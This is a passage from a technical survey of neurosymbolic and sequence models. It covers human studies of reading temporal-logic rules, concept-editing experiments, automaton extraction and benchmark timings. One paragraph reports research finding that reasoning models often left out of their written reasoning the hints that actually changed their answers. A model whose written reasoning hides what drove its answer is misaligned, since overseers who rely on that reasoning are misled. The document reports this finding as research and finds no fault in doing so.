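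On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always said a rule guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%. Many participants tended to give that answer. More often than not, they were right about rules that guaranteed a win and wrong about rules that permitted a loss. Both effects were large, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.82 and 1.12 respectively.

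Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English version. Familiarity with formal logic helped somewhat. But the 13 participants who knew the subject well were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The workshop's supervisor usually has the easier task of checking one recording against one rule. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how researchers and students understand linear temporal logic, including whether they can match formulas to individual traces. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that people usually matched traces to formulas correctly, but less reliably when the trace broke the formula, which is the case a supervisor most needs to catch.

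Greenman and colleagues also found misconceptions about "eventually" and "until". The workshop's rule depends on such a detail, because it would be wrong with "until" alone. Participants made many mistakes when they translated English into logic but tended to do well when they translated logic into English. A manager may therefore be able to read a rule that they could not have written.

Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Stan and colleagues cite experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran with 3,800 people. Participants who saw a transparent model were less able to detect and correct its large errors than those who saw an opaque one, probably because they had too much information to take in.

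### When the rules grow

Siu and colleagues found that neither a rule's length nor its nesting significantly affected accuracy, though there was a slight trend towards more errors. Their rules had only 17 to 49 symbols, however, so the test provides little evidence about much longer ones. Stan and colleagues expect readability to fall with size. They note that a decision tree with ten levels is fully explicit but could still overwhelm a layperson, and they cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Shortening a list of rules makes it easier to read but tends to remove the exceptions.

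How a developer writes the rules can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose the workshop has ten rules like the one about inspection, each concerning a different pair of activities. As a list, they take ten lines. A single automaton for all ten must track which of the ten required activities have happened, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, plus one for "broken". With 20 activities, its table has 20,500 entries, which is more than any manager will check. Ten separate automata with three states each give the same verdicts and show the supervisor which rule the workers broke.

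### Correcting a symbol

If the supervisor relabels the second clip in the five-clip recording from "packaging" to "welding", the verdict stays the same, but the violation moves to clip 3, where it belongs. People can predict this effect because the rule is explicit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of artificial tests for concept-based models, measures the value of such corrections by how much accuracy improves when a user may change a limited number of symbols. That value depends on which symbols people look at.

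Many experiments on corrections use concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts and then compute the final label from those concepts alone. They resemble neurosymbolic models, but their last step usually uses learned weights instead of a given rule, and most learn the concepts from concept labels.

Corrections work well when a computer makes them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shifted concept values towards the correct ones for every test image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. On CUB, the corrections fixed 61% of errors but also made 10% of the right answers wrong. A control with shuffled concepts indicated that the benefit depended on correcting the right concepts.

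In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the concepts are words in a caption, and adding one concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the added concept came from a list for the correct class, so it revealed part of the answer. A user who doesn't know the answer could not make the same correction.

### Corrections by people

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 people in total. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. Some people had no help, some saw the model's label, some saw the label and six concepts such as "striped chest", and some could also change those concepts and see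 the label update.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from the label. Adding the concepts raised accuracy by another two to four points, which was not significant in either experiment. The best groups were only about three points more accurate than the model alone, which was right 80% of the time. But on emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

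People were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones. With the sparrow photographs, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgment, they changed 22% and 9%. People's accuracy was 88% on sparrow photographs where they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% on the others. Editing brought no such benefit with the emails.

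About a third of the participants who could edit never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). People who choose to edit may be more attentive, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding those who never edited made no difference in the email task. Activities such as welding are probably more like the sparrow concepts, such as a striped chest, than the email concepts, such as "time pressure", so the sparrow result seems the better guide to the workshop. Even in the sparrow task, people left two thirds of the wrong concepts uncorrected.

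Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested 12 people with expertise in dermatology on photographs of skin conditions. The participants made 93 changes to the model's concepts, but only 14 of these changed its diagnosis. Those who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none, a negligible difference in such a small group.

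The edits usually made the concepts more accurate but not the model's diagnoses. One likely reason is that the small neural network that computed the diagnosis from the concepts did not weigh them as a dermatologist would. An explicit rule would at least let a doctor see which edits matter, though the diagnosis could still be wrong if the rule were wrong.

The experts agreed with the model's diagnosis on 82% of the photographs where they edited none of the concepts, although the model was right on only 70% of all the photographs. Where they did edit concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helps people judge how far to trust the model, but the experts may have edited concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

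In a second experiment, 104 people without special expertise played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Each group had only 13 people, and the combined effect was barely significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Letting people edit the concepts brought no significant further gain.

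Blackjack involves a series of moves, but the model evaluated each position separately. Bogani and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to sequences, in which Das and colleagues (2023) showed concept-based explanations to people playing two games. The players then played better unaided, so the explanations worked as training. The experiment had only 15 people per group, and the players could not edit the concepts.

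### Correcting the rule

Changing a rule takes little work once someone knows the right formula, but non-experts often get formulas wrong. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that lets them label example traces as allowed or not allowed instead. For example, one candidate rule might let a single inspection cover all later packaging, while another requires a separate inspection for each packaging step. The system can show the user ⟨inspecting, packaging, packaging⟩, which only the first rule allows, and the user's label then eliminates one of the two rules.

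Each answer removes every candidate formula that disagrees with it. In the best case, 20 answers would narrow a million formulas to one. The method assumes that the user knows the intended behaviour, and a single wrong answer could remove the correct formula. This is a real risk because people are less reliable at recognising traces that break a rule.

### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

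Researchers can also inspect end-to-end networks, so a fair comparison has to include what those methods reveal. For a recurrent network, one option is to turn the trained network into an automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple procedure:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record its internal vector, the list of numbers it carries from step to step, after each one.
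2. Treat each distinct vector as a state. Two sequences that lead to the same vector share a state, because the network will respond identically to whatever follows.
3. For each state and symbol, note which vector comes next. This gives the transitions.
4. Read the network's output at each vector to find out which states accept.

A network that has learned to check whether the number of inspections is even should ideally yield an automaton with two states. In practice, the network's vectors are rarely identical, so researchers have to group similar ones. If a group contains vectors from two histories that the network would later treat differently, the automaton no longer represents the network faithfully.

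Faithfulness should be measured by how often the automaton and the network agree, including on the network's mistakes, rather than by the automaton's accuracy on the true labels. In the tests of DeepDFA, the automata extracted from recurrent networks had low accuracy on the larger rules, but without knowing the networks' own accuracy, we can't tell whether the extraction failed or the networks never learned the rules.

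*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) extracts transducers, automata that write output as they read input, and reports that they perform very well. It says that attempts to extract automata from transformers have had mixed success, and that transformers may not reliably learn such rules.

Video is harder still to interpret, because the network receives lists of numbers instead of named symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata that can handle infinitely many inputs. A transition might be labelled with a range of numbers instead of a word like "inspecting", which the workshop's automaton uses, and a person would still have to work out what the range means.

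### Inspecting transformers

Another approach is to restrict a transformer so that it can be turned into a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen limited each part of the network to reading and writing discrete variables. After training, software converts the weights into Python code that computes the same function, so the code is as faithful to the model as a neurosymbolic model's rule is. But the method does not work on standard transformers that are already trained, and the variables have no meaningful names until a person works out what they represent.

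Researchers studying ordinary language models look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how these features influence one another in a simplified copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers then tested their account by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as expected. They reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This method could complement a neurosymbolic trace because it can examine the step from raw input to symbol, which the trace leaves unexplained.

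A language model's written reasoning is the easiest explanation to read but the least guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may differ, but nothing in their design forces the written steps to include what determined the answer.

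## How do accuracy and computing cost change with longer sequences and larger rules?

The computing time of sequence models has mostly grown in proportion to sequence length, which is manageable. It can grow much faster with larger rules and more symbols.

### Where the time goes

Exact probabilities take a lot of computation because they require weighted model counting, which belongs to #P, a class of problems that involve counting all solutions instead of finding one. No known method is fast in every case. Compiling formulas into circuits before training, as NeSyA does, saves time only when the circuits are reasonably small.

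Automata can also become enormous. Suppose every part in the workshop carries a tag with n lights, each on or off, and each recording ends when the workers package one part. The rule requires the packaged part's tag to match the tag of a part they inspected earlier. An LTLf formula can state this with one short clause per light, but the automaton reads the recording forwards, so it needs a different state for every set of tags the workers may have inspected so far. Two lights allow 4 tags and 16 sets of tags, while five lights allow 32 tags and about 4.3 billion sets. With n lights there are 2^(2^n) sets, the doubly exponential growth of the worst case.

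The order of the calculation also slows it down. An automaton's state after clip 200 depends on its state after clip 199, so programs usually work through a recording one clip at a time. This makes poor use of a GPU, a chip that is fast because it does many calculations at once. NeSyA's calculation could run in parallel, because matrix multiplications can be grouped in any way. A program could multiply neighbouring pairs of transition matrices simultaneously, then pairs of the results, and cover 200 steps in eight rounds, although this takes more arithmetic in total. Andreoni and colleagues call this evaluation inherently sequential, which is therefore too strong for NeSyA.

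### Exact and fuzzy methods on the driving rules

Manginas and colleagues timed several systems on their three driving rules. On the largest rule, with 30 pictures per sequence, NeSyA took 0.08 seconds to update its network on a batch of 16 sequences, and DeepStochLog took about 30 seconds. DeepProbLog was slower still. Even on the smallest rule, it took 140 seconds for one update on a single sequence of 15 pictures, compared with 0.02 seconds for NeSyA.

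All three systems compute the same probability, so they are equally accurate, but only some are fast enough for practical training. NeSyA trained on 200 sequences for 100 passes. At the measured speeds, the same training would take DeepStochLog about 11 hours on the largest rule and DeepProbLog about a month on the smallest. NeSyA is faster because it compiles only the short formulas on the automaton's transitions and reuses them at every step. DeepProbLog processes the whole sequence at once, which involves 45 true-or-false facts for just 15 pictures with three symbols each.

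The next table compares NeSyA with FuzzyA, the fuzzy automaton. Accuracy is label accuracy, averaged over five runs, and guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | Pictures per sequence | NeSyA: accuracy | FuzzyA: accuracy | NeSyA: training time | FuzzyA: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 3 symbols | 10 | 100% | 91% | 0.8 min | 10.8 min |
| 3 states, 3 symbols | 20 | 100% | 77% | 1.2 min | 21.4 min |
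| 3 states, 3 symbols | 30 | 100% | 98% | 1.7 min | 31.7 min |
| 4 states, 4 symbols | 10 | 98% | 70% | 1.1 min | 22.5 min |
| 4 states, 4 symbols | 20 | 99% | 69% | 1.7 min | 43.7 min |
| 4 states, 4 symbols | 30 | 94% | 55% | 2.3 min | 55.9 min |
| 6 states, 5 symbols | 10 | 100% | 78% | 2.3 min | 29.9 min |
| 6 states, 5 symbols | 20 | 99% | 70% | 3.0 min | 57.7 min |
| 6 states, 5 symbols | 30 | 97% | 50% | 3.8 min | 86.6 min |

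FuzzyA took 13 to 26 times as long, and its accuracy fell to chance on the largest rule. Its accuracy on the smallest rule was also low, at 77%, but the standard deviation was 22 points, so the low score was probably due to a few failed runs rather than sequence length.

These figures come from the original FuzzyA code. Andreoni and colleagues used the later version, which processes whole batches at once, and their own implementation of NeSyA. In their tests, FuzzyA was about as accurate as NeSyA on short sequences and faster on all but the smallest rules. Published running times therefore depend on the software as well as the method.

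### More classes of image

In *Time to Reason* (August 2026), Andreoni and colleagues tested other methods on the same short sequences as ∂LTLf, with rules that grow with the number of image classes. The table shows average concept accuracy. The last two columns give the time each method spent on the rule, or on the network that replaced it, per pass through the training data.

| Method | 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes | Time, 2 classes | Time, 8 classes |
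|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∂LTLf (Product) | 99.9% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 89.2% | 0.05 s | 0.06 s |
| FuzzyA, later version | 99.9% | 97.7% | 93.4% | 88.9% | 0.15 s | 3.5 s |
| NeSyA | 99.9% | 97.7% | 92.3% | 87.6% | 0.19 s | 7.8 s |
| FuzzyA, original | 77.2% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 19.7% | 0.10 s | 3.3 s |
| T-ILR | 99.9% | 62.2% | 32.1% | 19.9% | 0.12 s | 0.36 s |
| Transformer | 69.8% | 34.9% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
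| GRU | 63.5% | 32.0% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 0.003 s | 0.002 s |

As the number of classes grew, the best three methods lost accuracy at about the same rate. The number of training sequences stayed at 800, so the methods had to distinguish more classes using the same number of yes-or-no labels. Going from six classes to eight raised NeSyA's time from 1.0 to 7.8 seconds because its automaton grew, while ∂LTLf, which has no automaton, hardly slowed down.

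These times exclude running the perception module, which every method has to do, so the difference in total training time would be smaller. They also exclude the time needed to build the automaton, which would increase the difference.

Concept accuracy is an unfair test of the GRU and the transformer, which are trained end to end. Nothing in their training connects an output with the name "3", so a network could separate all the digits perfectly and still score close to zero. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion of Andreoni and colleagues that this task requires explicit temporal logic. Label accuracy is a better basis for comparison. With eight classes it was 85% for the GRU, 88% for the transformer and 96% for ∂LTLf. The original FuzzyA reached 87% while naming only a fifth of the images correctly, which suggests that most of these sequences had the same label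 and that the GRU and the transformer had learned little.

### Sequences of up to 200 steps

Andreoni and colleagues also varied the sequence length from 20 to 200 steps for two fixed rules, one with four classes and one with eight. The table shows label accuracy and time per pass for the rule with eight classes.

| Steps | ∂LTLf: accuracy | NeSyA: accuracy | FuzzyA: accuracy | ∂LTLf: time | NeSyA: time | FuzzyA: time |
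|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 0.16 s | 3.4 s | 2.3 s |
| 60 | 94.7% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 0.44 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 0.79 s | 17.4 s | 11.9 s |
| 200 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 1.57 s | 32.6 s | 23.8 s |

Andreoni and colleagues report that ∂LTLf was significantly more accurate than both automaton methods from 60 steps onwards. Its lead over FuzzyA became large, but its lead over NeSyA stayed below two percentage points, and ∂LTLf and NeSyA differed by less than one point in concept accuracy. It is still surprising that an approximation did better than exact probabilities, and they do not settle why. With four classes, no such gap appeared at any length. The two rules also used different patterns, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for the difference.

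The end-to-end networks did much worse. With eight classes, the GRU and the transformer got between 52% and 64% of labels right, on rules the researchers had chosen to keep the labels fairly balanced. With four classes, the GRU stayed near 79%, while the transformer fell from 80% at 20 steps to 67% at 200. So 800 labelled sequences were enough to learn the symbols when the rule was given, but too few for these networks to learn the task without it. Some of the gap may be due to the training settings, which the researchers took from an earlier benchmark and did not tune for each method.

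The speed of ∂LTLf depends on which operators the rule contains. The rule with eight classes uses "until", which the program evaluates one step at a time, so a sequence ten times longer took about ten times as long to process. The rule with four classes needs only "always" and "eventually", which a GPU can evaluate over all steps at once. On this rule, ∂LTLf took less than 0.01 seconds at every length, while NeSyA's time rose from 0.6 to 5.9 seconds. Like ∂LTLf, T-ILR doesn't use an automaton, but it took 9.3 seconds on the same rule at 200 steps.

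### How this compares with real data

At 25 frames per second, 200 frames of video last eight seconds. The CAVIAR recordings that Manginas and colleagues used have 82 to 1,054 frames, averaging 411. An eight-hour shift in the workshop would contain 2,880 ten-second clips. If NeSyA's time kept growing in proportion to sequence length, the rule with eight classes would take about eight minutes per pass through 800 such shifts. That is manageable, and recognising the 2.3 million clips would probably take longer. Nobody has tested whether training would still find the right symbols when one label covers 2,880 clips.

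Event logs can be just as long. A public dataset of ship movements near Brest, France, has 454,858 entries for 806 pairs of ships, or about 564 per pair. Each entry records which of 11 relations hold, such as whether both ships are in open water. These relations could combine in up to 2,048 ways, whereas the largest test of ∂LTLf used eight classes of image. In text, 200 sentences make only a short report, and a rule about its contents might have to refer to dozens of people and events.

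Real procedures also contain more than four rules. The ten workshop rules discussed earlier need only three states each when the supervisor marks them separately. If the supervisor gives a single mark for all ten, an exact calculation needs the combined automaton with 1,025 states, whose full transition matrix has about a million entries per clip. Multiplying the ten separate probabilities would take much less computation, but the result is exact only if the rules are independent.

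Andreoni and colleagues use only artificial sequences because they know of no real dataset that is large enough for their tests and records whether each sequence satisfies an LTLf formula.

### Speed of general frameworks

Most neurosymbolic software is not designed for sequences. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) compared DeepProbLog and Scallop with DomiKnowS, a Python framework that treats rules as constraints on a network's outputs. None of their four small tasks involves order in time. The table shows training time per example.

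| Task | DomiKnowS | DeepProbLog | Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 37.7 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.5 ms |
| Check statements about people and places | 14.9 ms | 20.7 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Compare two lists of numbers | 77.5 ms | 5.5 ms | 0.9 ms |
| "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" | 81.0 ms | 755.1 ms | 13.2 ms |

Scallop was fastest on three tasks, partly because it can limit its calculation to the most likely proofs. This is the approximation that distorted its probabilities in the LTLZinc example. On the last task, LEFT, a system that handles only questions about images, took 6.2 milliseconds, less than half of Scallop's time. As with NeSyA, specialising made the system faster. Sinha and colleagues also found that most frameworks require users to write the code that connects raw data to the rules, and the table doesn't include the time this takes.

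### When the program lists every explanation

The limits are clearest in systems based on answer set programming, which list all the combinations of symbols that agree with a label. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) reviewed 23 of these systems. NeurASP learned to add as many as four handwritten digits but ran out of time with six. There are 10 ways for two digits to sum to 9, but 55,252 ways for six digits to sum to 27.

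A program could add the digits faster by keeping a probability for each running total, just as NeSyA keeps one for each state. For 30 digits, this takes at most about 81,000 multiplications. The time limit is therefore a result of listing combinations rather than of the difficulty of the sum.

Embed2Sym avoids the list in another way. It trains an end-to-end network on the answers, groups the network's internal descriptions of the images into clusters, and then uses the rule to name the clusters. Digits need only ten clusters however many images there are, so it could handle sums of 30 digits with 66% accuracy. But the method gains speed by losing data efficiency, which is the main reason for giving a model the rule. With only 1,000 labelled pairs of digits, it scored 72%, compared with 85–95% for the other systems.

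Card games are harder because there are 52 symbols. In one task, the system is given four playing cards, and the only training label is which player won. Each label is consistent with 800,000 to 5 million card combinations, and two systems that list them did not finish within 24 hours. Embed2Rule, which also begins with an end-to-end network, finished in 3 hours and 40 minutes and reached 86% accuracy.

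Rader and Russo conclude that the field relies on simple tasks and hand-written knowledge. In 11 of the 23 systems, people write the rules in full, and in another six they supply much of the background knowledge. The hardest images that any of the systems learned from without symbol labels were 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories.

### Faster engines

Many logic programs still run on CPUs, while neural networks run on GPUs. *XLOG*, a July 2026 white paper by Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov of the company Brainyblaze Dynamics, describes an engine that runs both on a GPU. On MNIST addition, the engine was about as accurate as Scallop (95.6% against 94.7%), and the paper does not claim that it is faster.

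The clearest gain came from reusing compiled circuits. Training for three passes took 89 seconds when the engine compiled the circuit once and 243 seconds when it recompiled the circuit on every pass. The benefit grows with the number of passes and would be about 25-fold over 30 passes. NeSyA already compiles its formulas once, so it has less to gain from reuse.

On five small programs, XLOG took 45 to 100 times as long as ProbLog2, an established system that runs on an ordinary processor. One reason is that XLOG checks every new circuit against the original formula, which took about 99% of the compilation time in a separate test. Dubrovin and colleagues also found that avoiding data transfers between the GPU and the main processor saved only about 16% of a training step at a realistic batch size. Running on a GPU would therefore not by itself make a method practical if it has to list millions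 of combinations.
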